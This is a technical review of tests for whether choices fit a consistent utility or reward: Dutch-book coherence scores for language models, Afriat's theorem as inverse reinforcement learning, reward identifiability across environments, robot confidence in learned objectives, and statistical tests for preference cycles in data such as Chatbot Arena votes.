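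*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no check, because doubling the stakes doubles the profit. Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at 1 so that the profit measures the degree of incoherence. The largest guaranteed profit then equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent. In the example, changing each of the three probabilities by 0.011 is enough.

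*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes scoring AI models by this profit and by how far their efficiency index falls below 1 when they divide budgets. A third score would test whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain a model's bets on uncertain events. The scores compare a model's answers only with one another, so they need no recorded outcomes or human judgments. The conditions behind them are also exact, so answers that pass cannot fail any other test of the same standard.

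Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because answers given in different roles don't have to agree. Conflicting answers to two wordings of the same problem count as a violation.

*Revealed Rationality* is a proposal without experiments. Andrews and Sarkar tried the probability test on 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges and, for each of 100 stock-date pairs, asked about all 14 events that can be built from those ranges, each in a separate session.

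The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.2% of the stake, compared with 20% for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared forecast errors ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Neither rounding nor random variation explains the result for GPT-OSS-120B. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.005%, and 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. A note that the user had a gut feeling of "around 70%" greatly increased the incoherence, and even a mention of morning coffee increased it. But the incoherence almost disappeared when a single query covered all 14 events, so the mistake may be assuming that separate sessions draw on one shared set of probabilities.

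The same doubt applies to budget tests of language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory is about a single agent with explicit budgets, while these tests treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the basket. The tests' results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

### Afriat's theorem as inverse reinforcement learning

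A solution to Afriat's inequalities gives a utility function that explains the observed choices, so the theorem is also a method of IRL. Suppose Priya had bought the baskets the other way round, with two apples and four loaves when apples were expensive, and four apples and two loaves when bread was expensive. Each basket would have cost $8 when she bought it and $10 at the other prices. These choices are consistent, and setting u = 0 and λ = 1 for both purchases solves the inequalities. Krishnamurthy's formula then gives the utility function as the smaller of 2a + b − 8 and a + 2b − 8.

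The utility a × b explains the same purchases equally well, but the two functions rank some other baskets differently. The first ranks eight apples and one loaf above three of each, while the second reverses that order. Krishnamurthy therefore recommends estimating the whole set of utility functions that fit and using it to bound predictions of future choices.

Standard IRL algorithms assume that a person acts on some reward and then look for it, while Afriat's theorem gives a way to test first whether any utility function fits the person's choices. The observer can also make the test more demanding by choosing the budgets.

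*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a radar that may be adapting its signals to a goal. A drone's manoeuvres act as prices and the radar's settings as purchases. If the settings satisfy GARP, the observer can estimate the radar's goal and predict what it will do next. If they don't, the observer may have measured the settings inaccurately, or the radar may have detected the probing and responded badly on purpose to hide its goal.

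### Consistent choices, wrong goal

The main objection to these tests is that an agent can be perfectly consistent in pursuing the wrong goal. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Andreoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which even very drunk people made choices that were fairly consistent with GARP.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, show how this can happen in medical decisions. They asked several language models from 2025 to diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or to defer. From the models' decisions and stated probabilities, they estimated how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

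When the prompt included GPT-5's own probability estimate, the estimated costs explained all of its decisions at the high reasoning setting. But the costs GPT-5 reported when asked matched only 58% of its decisions. Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, though often too far or not far enough, and sometimes the wrong way. A clinician who checked only for consistency could therefore approve a model that weighs missed illnesses quite differently than the clinician intended.

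Andrews accepts the objection and replies that consistency scores should supplement other evaluations and training signals. Passing the test shows there is at least one goal to examine, and the analyst can then compare the utility functions that fit the model's choices with what people want. This is a good defence of using the tests to evaluate models, but a weaker reason to train models to be consistent, since training could make a model pursue a bad goal more reliably.

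Exact consistency isn't always necessary for examining a goal, either. When the prompt gave no probabilities, the costs that Yamin and colleagues estimated explained only 61–82% of decisions, depending on the model. Those estimates still helped predict how much a model's decisions would improve when the prompt specified the right costs, with a correlation of 0.56 between predicted and actual improvement.

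## Behaviour that no reward function explains

Budget tests can reveal contradictions in one person's choices because the prices change between choices. IRL often starts from behaviour under one fixed set of conditions, where a contradiction is almost impossible. To test the model, an analyst has to change the conditions or restrict the reward function.

### One environment

An environment consists of the states a person can be in, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It does not include the reward. If the behavioural model says that people act optimally, no behaviour in any environment can refute it. This is because a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

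Adding noise to the model makes little difference. Take Omar, who goes to bed early or late each night. If he goes early he wakes up rested, and if he goes late he wakes up tired. He goes to bed early on 60% of the days when he is rested and 90% of the days when he is tired. Under maximal causal entropy, where a person trades reward against randomness, three equations describe his behaviour (with the noise level set to 1):

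- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)
- V(s) = ln of the sum of e^Q(s, a) over all actions
- P(a in state s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here r is the reward, Q is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of being in state s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The second line is the soft Bellman equation. Taking logarithms in the third line and substituting the first gives:

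r(s, a) = ln P(a in state s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this formula also works in reverse. An analyst can pick any numbers for V, insert the observed probabilities, and get a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour. The simplest choice is V = 0 in every state, which makes each action's reward the logarithm of its probability. Omar then gets −0.51 for an early night and −0.92 for a late one when rested, and −0.11 and −2.30 when tired. The soft Bellman equation holds because the probabilities in each state add to 1, and ln 1 = 0.

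The only behaviour this rules out is never taking some available action, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. No finite record can show that a probability is exactly zero, so this exception rarely helps.

Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards but only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities in the behaviour. The n missing numbers are the values V, which the analyst can choose freely.

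Economists reached this conclusion separately while studying their version of the problem, dynamic discrete choice. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) describes it as well known that the unrestricted model can explain any choice data and therefore has no empirical content. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the equations used in dynamic discrete choice are closely related to those used in inverse reinforcement learning.

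The rewards that fit may still make different predictions. Setting V to zero means assuming that Omar never thought about the next morning, and Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption. A reward chosen this way predicts that Omar would keep the same bedtimes even if sleep stopped making him feel rested.

### Two environments

Now a baby arrives, and Omar wakes up tired whatever time he goes to bed. His bedtime no longer affects the next day, so his log odds of an early night depend only on the immediate rewards:

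- With the baby: log odds = r(s, early) − r(s, late)
- Before the baby: log odds = r(s, early) − r(s, late) + γ × (V(rested) − V(tired))

If the reward is the same in both periods, the log odds differ by γ × (V(rested) − V(tired)). This amount doesn't depend on how Omar feels that evening. His odds of an early night before the baby must therefore be the same multiple of his odds with the baby, whether he is rested or tired. (With the baby, he might still be rested on the first evening or after a night at his mother's.)

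| Omar's state | Early nights with the baby | Early nights before the baby | Multiple of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Tired | 60% | 90% | 6 |

The multiples differ, so no reward function explains both periods, although infinitely many explain each period alone.

If Omar had gone to bed early on 69% of tired evenings before the baby, both multiples would have been 1.5. With γ = 0.9 and the lowest reward set to zero, the rewards would then be 0.71 for either bedtime when rested, 0.41 for an early night when tired and 0 for a late one. The only other rewards that fit would add the same constant to all of these. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two environments differ enough, a shared reward either doesn't exist or is unique up to an added constant.

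Their proof involves one equation for each state and action, so n × k equations. The unknowns are the values of the n states in each environment, 2n in total. One unknown is redundant because adding a constant to every reward changes the values without changing the behaviour. The number of conditions that the behaviour must meet is therefore:

n × k − (2n − 1) = n × (k − 2) + 1

The system is heavily over-determined once there are more than two actions. Ten states and four actions give 21 conditions. Even with two actions, one condition remains, and in Omar's case it is that the two multiples must be equal.

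*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments, and to two people who face the same environment but discount the future differently. Once two environments determine the reward, the model predicts every probability in a third, which adds another n × (k − 1) conditions.

A violation is evidence that at least one assumption is wrong, but it doesn't identify which. Omar's reward may have changed with the baby, he may not believe that early nights help, or his choices may have become less consistent. If they were about 4.4 times as noisy with the baby as before, one reward would explain all four percentages in the table. Letting the noise level vary can remove one condition that the data must meet. This example has only one such condition, but the larger example has 21, so 20 would remain.

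Often there is no second environment in which to test inferred preferences. Rawat and Rust describe researchers who inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from choices made under very high taxes, to predict what lower taxes would do. Denmark's tax on new cars had varied little, so the researchers had few chances to check whether the same preferences would explain choices under a different tax.

### Rewards limited to a few features

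A single environment can produce a contradiction if the analyst restricts the reward. Suppose Omar cares only about how rested he is, so his reward depends on his state and not on his bedtime. Before the baby, his log odds of an early night would then be γ × (V(rested) − V(tired)) in both states, so he would go to bed early equally often whether rested or tired. He doesn't, so no reward that depends only on his state fits his behaviour. Cao and colleagues' general test is whether a system of linear equations like this one has a solution.

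When there is no exact solution, they suggest a least-squares compromise. For Omar, the compromise sets the log odds of an early night to 1.30 whether he is rested or tired, which is a probability of 79%. The observed log odds are 0.90 lower when he is rested and 0.90 higher when he is tired, and these gaps measure how badly the restriction fails.

Assuming that Omar cares only about his bedtime fails too. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* gives a case with two states and two actions in which the rewards don't depend on the state. Neither state is then better than the other, so choices can't depend on the state either. But according to the paper, this kind of check can miss a false restriction, because some reward that satisfies the restriction may happen to fit the data.

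Robots usually work with restricted rewards. Engineers give the robot a list of features, such as speed or distance from a table, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Consider a coffee machine that knows only one feature, strength, with values of −1 for weak, 0 for medium and 1 for strong. If the weight is positive, strong coffee is best, and if it is negative, weak coffee is best. Medium is never the single best option, so a customer who always orders medium contradicts the model. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) use a two-feature version of this example in *Should Robots be Obedient?*

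Noise weakens the contradiction but doesn't remove it. The Boltzmann formula gives medium coffee at most a one-in-three chance of being ordered, whatever the weight. If a customer orders it 60% of the time over hundreds of visits, no weight fits those orders. The machine needs another feature, such as distance from medium strength.

### Feasible reward sets

An analyst can keep every reward function that is consistent with a person's behaviour instead of choosing one. If the person acts optimally, each action they take must have a long-run value at least as high as any alternative. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that these requirements are linear inequalities in the rewards. The rewards that satisfy all of them form the feasible reward set. Observing the person in a new environment adds inequalities, so the set can shrink but never grow.

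Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

Suppose the same agent later walks 12 steps to x when y is only 3 steps away. If x and y are both better than the corridors, and all corridors are equally good, no reward explains both choices. Without those assumptions, the feasible set is never empty, because a constant reward satisfies every inequality in every maze. An analyst who assumes exact optimality should therefore check whether the only remaining explanation is that the agent doesn't care where it goes.

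Using several environments also makes the estimates more accurate. Amin and Singh simulated an agent on a grid of 100 squares, one worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They tried 100 random mazes and several settings of a standard IRL method. With only one maze, even the best combination of maze and settings misestimated at least one square's reward by more than 5.

If an experimenter can design any environment, the number of experiments Amin and Singh's fastest method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The method finds the best and worst states through pairwise choices. For every other state, it offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Each answer about a gamble halves the range of possible rewards, and either answer is compatible with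 the earlier ones, so the method estimates rewards efficiently but cannot detect contradictions. To test the model, the experimenter also has to ask some questions whose answers the model already predicts.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends feasible sets to several imperfect demonstrators. The analyst sets a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best achievable reward, and keeps the rewards under which all of them stay within their limits. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to one, which excludes a reward of zero everywhere but still allows equal rewards. Equal rewards always satisfy the limits, so the feasible set is never empty here either.

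For example, two people repeatedly choose between actions A and B. One chooses A 90% of the time and the other chooses B 90% of the time. The analyst declares that each falls short of the maximum expected reward by at most 0.05. The first person's choices allow A's reward to exceed B's by up to 0.5, but the second person's allow a lead of at most 0.056. The two people's limits are swapped for B's lead over A, so both rewards must lie between 0.47 and 0.53.

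If the true rewards are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, the second person falls short by 0.45. The analyst has overrated that person and excluded the true reward, yet the calculation still returns an answer. Kim and colleagues' guarantees assume that the declared limits don't exclude the true reward, and the method provides no way to check this. The analyst could require the two rewards to differ by at least 0.1, which would leave no feasible reward and expose the conflict. But that adds another assumption, which two people who are indifferent would violate.

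### Measuring how well any objective explains a person

A robot that works with people can't rely on a strict contradiction to show that its model is wrong, because human movements are so noisy that almost any movement is possible. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) propose a graded measure in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates both what the person wants and how well its list of features can explain what the person did.

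The method uses β, the parameter for how reliably a person picks the best option. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the feature weights θ:

new belief in (θ, β) ∝ old belief in (θ, β) × P(behaviour, given θ and β)

The probability on the right comes from the Boltzmann formula. If some weights explain the behaviour well, belief moves towards those weights and a high β. If none do, belief moves towards a low β for all weights. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence. They keep the overall size of the weights fixed because doubling the weights and halving β would give the same predictions.

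The coffee machine shows how the update works. Say it considers two objectives, "stronger is better" and "weaker is better", and two values of β, 0.1 and 3, all equally likely at first:

| Orders so far | Belief that stronger is better | Belief that β is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One strong | 81% | 59% |
| Three strong | 97% | 92% |
| One medium | 50% | 12% |
| Three medium | 50% | 0.3% |

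Three medium orders don't help the machine choose between the two objectives, but they strongly suggest that neither explains the customer's behaviour. The high noise estimate is a warning here, whereas noise hid the contradiction in the earlier example of Alice, who finished her task on the last day. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside a person could stop and ask for clarification when the most likely β is below a threshold for every objective.

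They tested the method on a robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct objective with a high β. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't on the robot's list of objectives, its belief spread evenly over all the listed objectives at the lowest values of β. Combining all 12 demonstrations made the low confidence even clearer.

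Two other cases went less well. From a different starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. A missing feature can therefore go unnoticed if it correlates with a feature on the list. In the other case, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The best path under the robot's formula drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. One such demonstration left the robot unsure even though the right feature was on its list, but all 12 together pointed to the correct objective.

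### Learning less from a push

People also correct robots by pushing them during a task. The robot then has to respond almost immediately, so Bobu and colleagues use a faster estimate. The robot works out how the push would change the features on its list, and finds the gentlest push that would have changed them in the same way:

estimated β = k / (2c × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push))

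Effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and c is the weight the model gives to effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push almost straight down, so little effort is wasted and β is high. Someone who tilts the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but most of the effort doesn't change its height. If the wasted effort is eight times as large, the estimated β is one eighth as large.

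The robot converts β into a probability p that the push was about something on its list, and uses p to scale what it learns:

new weights = old weights − α × p × (change in the features)

Here α is the learning rate. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1, so they learn from every push in full. When p is near zero, the robot barely changes its weights. To learn how β relates to p, Bobu and colleagues told 12 more people what to correct and recorded their pushes. The estimated β was significantly higher when the feature being corrected was on the robot's list (p-value 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct an unlisted feature still changed the listed features noticeably, so a robot that learned from them in full would have learned something false.

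A user study with another 12 people compared this method with one that keeps β fixed. The participants corrected either the height of a cup or its angle. Each type of correction had two tasks, one in which the robot had the relevant feature on its list and one in which it didn't. The researchers measured how far the features of the robot's final path were from those of the desired path, and how much the robot's weights shifted during learning.

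| Outcome | Feature on the list | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired path's features | no significant difference (p = 0.9991) | lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Wandering of the weights | no significant difference (p = 0.1584) | less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between methods. This fits the design, since the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the missing feature.

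The study was small and the tasks were simple. The researchers also chose the objectives, so they always knew whether the relevant feature was missing. Outside a laboratory, nobody supplies that information, and a low β has several possible causes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a failure of the Boltzmann formula. They also expect longer feature lists to make detection harder, because some combination of features will explain almost any single push. The robot would then need many varied examples to rule out every combination.

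### Orders a robot would refuse

Milli and colleagues use a simpler check for a robot that receives orders. The robot finds the feature weights that best explain the orders so far and takes the best action under those weights, even if that means disobeying. If people sometimes make mistakes and the robot's model is right, this robot can eventually serve them better than one that always obeys. But in simulations where its model lacked some of the features people cared about, it could do worse than an obedient robot.

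The check relies on how this robot treats a person's first order. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the limit on the size of the weights is large enough, the robot will obey that order whenever some weights make the ordered action the best one. So if the robot refuses, no weights explain the order. The coffee machine, for example, would refuse a first order for medium.

The robot can run the check as follows:

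1. Obey the first ten orders.
2. For each one, work out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received.
3. If the answer is almost always yes, start acting on the inferred weights. Otherwise, keep obeying.

In simulations with ten possible actions, this robot earned more reward than one without the check when features were missing, and as much when none were missing. Milli and colleagues didn't test it with people.

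An incorrect estimate of how noisy people are can't cause a refusal, because it only rescales the weights and leaves the best action unchanged. But people's actual mistakes can cause one. At β = 1, a customer who prefers stronger coffee would order medium 24% of the time, so the coffee machine would refuse about a quarter of these first orders even though its model was correct. The check therefore suits robots with many features, where few actions are impossible to explain. With only one feature and ten actions at different levels of it, only the highest and lowest can be best.

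Milli and colleagues' robot obeys a person whose behaviour it can't explain, whereas Bobu and colleagues' robot mostly disregards a push it can't explain. The difference is reasonable because a robot can carry out an order as given, but a push doesn't specify the rest of the movement, so the robot would have to guess what the person wanted.

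## Telling a contradiction from sampling noise

A customer who orders the wrong coffee by mistake can make a correct model look wrong. Similarly, a small sample of votes on AI responses can contain a majority cycle that the population doesn't have. An analyst who finds an inconsistency needs to know how much inconsistency chance alone would produce.

### False cycles from a few votes

Suppose a Bradley-Terry reward is exactly right for three responses. In the population, 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. An analyst asks five people about each pair, with different people for each. The majority of five favours A over B with probability 0.59, B over C with probability 0.59, and A over C with probability 0.68. A cycle can arise in two ways:

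- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A: 0.59 × 0.59 × 0.32 = 0.11
- B beats A, C beats B and A beats C: 0.41 × 0.41 × 0.68 = 0.11

So about 22% of such samples contain a false cycle. The next table shows that adding votes reduces this risk slowly, especially when preferences are closer to even.

| Votes per pair | True shares of 51%, 51% and 52% | True shares of 55%, 55% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% |
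| 5 | 25% | 22% |
| 25 | 25% | 15% |
| 101 | 23% | 4% |
| 1,001 | 12% | almost 0 |

If people were exactly indifferent, the chance that three responses form a cycle would stay at 25% for any odd number of votes. Ten equally good responses contain 120 groups of three, so on average 30 of those groups would form a cycle.

The cycle sum takes into account the margins that a majority tally ignores, but an estimated cycle sum is almost never exactly zero. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry requires 69.2% to prefer A to C. With 100 votes per pair, even the closest possible result, 60, 60 and 69 votes, gives a cycle sum of 0.01.

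Sampling error matters much more than rounding. The standard error of a log odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of votes and p is the share preferring one response. With 100 votes per pair and shares near 50%, the standard error is 0.2 for each pair and 0.2 × √3, or 0.35, for the sum around a loop of three. Chance could therefore easily produce a cycle sum of up to about 0.7 in either direction. In the earlier example where all three shares were 60%, the true cycle sum was 0.41. An analyst with 100 votes per pair would usually miss it, and would need about 600 per pair to detect it four times out of five.

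One pair with few votes can make the cycle sum imprecise. If two pairs have 10,000 votes each and the third has five, the standard error of the sum is still about 0.9.

### The parametric bootstrap

A large dataset has many overlapping loops, so it helps to have a single measure of inconsistency, such as the cyclic share of the squared log odds from the Hodge decomposition. Because this measure adds up squares, noise makes it positive even when Bradley-Terry is exactly right. The parametric bootstrap uses simulation to find out how large it would be in that case:

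1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to the real votes.
2. Calculate the cyclic share of the real votes.
3. For each pair, simulate as many votes as people actually cast, using the probability from the fitted model.
4. Calculate the cyclic share of the simulated votes in exactly the same way.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times.
6. Count how many simulated datasets are at least as inconsistent as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

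Unanimous pairs need an adjustment because their log odds are infinite. A common solution is to add half a vote to each side, so a result of 20 to 0 gives log odds of ln(20.5/0.5), or 3.7.

The simulation treats all votes as independent. If a few raters cast many of the votes, the real data will vary more than the simulated data, and the p-value will be too small.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop similar tests for comparisons that record how much better one item is, such as the winning margin in a game. They point out that Jiang and colleagues called the cyclic part a certificate of reliability but gave no formal procedure for using it. If every margin is equally noisy, the simulated range doesn't depend on the items' scores, so any scores will do for the simulation. The bootstrap for votes starts with a fitted model because votes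 are noisier near 50% than near 90%, which makes the range depend on the scores.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing applied the bootstrap to votes from the Chatbot Arena website. The data contained 57,477 comparisons between 64 language models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the comparisons, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. A Bradley-Terry model of 32 language models has 31 free parameters, so the 74 log odds must meet 43 independent conditions.

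The cyclic share was 4.2%. In 2,000 simulated datasets, it averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of them. The p-value was 0.008, so noise is an unlikely explanation. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fitted model with one that gives every pair its own probability, gave almost the same p-value (0.007).

The finding is fairly robust, but it depends on how the analyst treats ties:

| Change to the analysis | p-value |
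|---|---|
| At least 50 votes per pair | 0.046 |
| At least 200 votes per pair | 0.008 |
| Ties count as half a win for each model | 0.06 |

Xing suspects that cycles arise because people find some differences hard to notice. Coding answers are probably the hardest to judge, and they had the highest share of cycles, 8.1% compared with the 4.5% expected from noise. Creative writing had 4.1% compared with an expected 2.9%, and mathematics showed no excess. But each topic had too few votes for a proper test, and even the coding result could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

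Three features of the data limit what the result shows. The votes pool many prompts and many people, and pooling can create cycles even when each voter is consistent. For example, one model may be best at code, another at poetry and a third at advice. The items compared are whole language models, so the test rejects a single score per model but doesn't show whether a reward could fit the responses to any one prompt. The website also chose which models to compare. The 74 pairs are 15% of the 496 possible ones, and the cyclic share could be different in the rest.

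### Significant but small

A p-value of 0.008 shows that the misfit is probably real but not that it is large. Xing measures its size in bits. The best Bradley-Terry fit loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, but most of that is noise. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 70.6, and noise alone would give about 43, one for each condition. Subtracting the expected noise leaves 27.6, or about 0.0013 bits per comparison.

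At that rate, a typical dataset of about 770 votes is twice as likely under the real preferences as under the best scalar reward. Near 50%, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to an error of about two percentage points in the predicted preference. That error hardly matters when one model wins 70% of the time, but it could reverse the order of two models that are nearly tied on a leaderboard.

Significance also depends on the amount of data. With 1.5 million votes on the same pairs, a misfit one hundredth as large would give a similar p-value. Conversely, the estimated excess in the coding votes was larger than in the full dataset but wasn't significant. An analyst should therefore report the size of the misfit along with the p-value.

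### The smallest detectable deviation

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, ask how small a deviation any test could detect. (Bradley-Terry-Luce is another name for the Bradley-Terry model.) They measure the deviation by the typical gap, over all pairs, between the real preference probabilities and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model. The detection threshold is the smallest gap at which some test can keep its worst-case rates of false alarms and missed deviations to a combined total of 50%. If people compare every pair of n items k times, then:

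detection threshold ∝ 1/√(nk)

Quadrupling either n or k halves the threshold. More items help because the number of pairs grows with the square of n, while the number of rewards to fit grows only with n. Makur and Singh prove that no test can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. Singh and Davidov's results for margins imply the same scaling.

For a fixed number of votes, the formula gives a lower threshold when there are fewer items. Comparing all pairs of 20 items 40 times each takes about as many votes as comparing all pairs of 40 items ten times each, but the threshold is about 30% lower. However, the developer learns nothing about the other 20 items.

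Makur and Singh's test scores the items with a random walk that moves more often towards items that win. It then adds up the squared gaps between the observed results and those the scores imply. Sampling noise makes the square of an observed share too large on average. For example, if two votes are coin tosses, an item's squared share of wins averages 0.375, although the true value is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The test instead counts how often a given item wins both of two votes, which averages 0.25. The formula doesn't give the exact cut-off for rejecting the model, so they propose setting it by a permutation test on the data.

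Passing the test doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. Makur and Singh show that a deviation of order 1/√n can make a ranking by random-walk scores differ from a ranking by average wins. If k is fixed as n grows, the detection threshold is also of order 1/√n, so a deviation near the limit of what a test can detect may change the ranking.

### What sparse datasets cannot test

Preference datasets for language models often contain two responses to each prompt and one label for each pair. The comparison graph then has no loops, so even millions of labels cannot contradict Bradley-Terry at the level of individual responses. Singh and Davidov prove the equivalent for margins, where the test statistic is exactly zero if the graph is a tree (connected, with no loops).

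Adding responses can create loops only if people judge the pairs separately. If a rater ranks four responses and an engineer splits the ranking into six pairs, the format of the task guarantees that the rater's labels for those pairs contain no loops.

Loops are still hard to interpret when each pair has only one label. Makur and Singh's test needs at least two votes on a pair, so it ignores pairs with one. For margins, Singh and Davidov show that the average squared residual in a large dataset approaches the cyclic part plus σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of the noise and m is the number of comparisons per pair. σ² can be estimated from the scatter among repeated comparisons. Without repeats, the analyst can separate noise from cycles only if σ² is known from another source.

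Data from many prompts allows a weak check of the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose each prompt has three responses, and three independent raters each judge one pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of a cycle is at most 25% for any rewards. If cycles appear in 35% of several thousand prompts, the model is wrong, although nobody can tell which cycles are real contradictions and which are noise. A rate below 25% proves little, because prompts with a clear best answer rarely produce cycles and can pull down the overall rate even if other prompts exceed the limit.

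Pairs that nobody compared can't be tested, but a test doesn't need data on every pair. When pairs are chosen at random from n items, Makur and Singh's guarantees require a multiple of n ln n pairs. For 1,000 items, n ln n is about 6,900, out of 499,500 possible pairs.

### Tversky's gamblers

Psychologists have argued about noise and circular preferences for more than fifty years. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) offered students five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble had a smaller prize than the one before it and a slightly better chance of winning. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large. Their preferences would be circular, because they would prefer each gamble to the next and the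 last to the first.

Eighteen students took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight who seemed to choose this way. Over five weeks, each judged all ten pairs 20 times. The first participant chose the larger prize in 75–85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15% of choices between the two extremes. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and five of those violations were significant by Tversky's test. One participant described using almost exactly the predicted rule. When asked whether the rule could lead to circular preferences, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

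In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) dispute the conclusion. They first point to a statistical error that Iverson and Falmagne had found in 1985. Tversky used a standard chi-square distribution, which is generally wrong when a model's conditions are inequalities. With the correct distribution, only one participant's violation was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the previous 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

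Their second objection is that a majority cycle doesn't show that anybody has circular preferences. In their example, a professor always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom, and this alone makes her choices form the familiar circle of two-thirds majorities. The test should therefore be whether a random utility model fits. For up to five options, such a model requires only that the shares around every triangle add up to between 1 and 2.

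By this test, six of Tversky's eight participants had choice shares outside the permitted range, but the violation was significant for only one of them. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting datasets, 23 fitted a random utility model perfectly and two violated it significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. But both violations came from the same person. Two independent false alarms would fall on the same person only about 4% of the time, so this person may really have had circular preferences.

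The experiment also shows why counting cycles is misleading. The two significant datasets contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, but 12 of the others contained more than 29, and six of those 12 fitted perfectly. Regenwetter and colleagues compare this to flipping ten coins 20 times each. It wouldn't be suspicious if none of them landed heads exactly ten times, but a single coin landing heads 20 times out of 20 would be strong evidence of bias. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) make a related criticism of the brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, which they say classified people by an improvised index of intransitivity with no underlying model of choice.

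### The replies

A non-significant result is weak evidence that preferences are transitive, especially with only 20 choices per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues' test missed 23% of randomly chosen violations in simulations. Bayesian methods compare how well the data support a transitive model and a less restrictive one, so their results can be evidence for either model. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews such analyses of Tversky's data and four replications. They found strong evidence against a random utility model for three of Tversky's eight participants and about a quarter of those in the replications. That quarter probably overstates how common circular preferences are, since at least one replication also screened its participants. Ranyard and colleagues conclude that the violations are real enough to need an explanation.

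Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, argues that choice shares can't settle the question. Suppose someone chooses within three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they choose the reverse of each. The choices in every round are circular, but the first three preferences each have a 66% share, which a random utility model can explain. An analyst can detect the circularity only by examining each round's three choices together.

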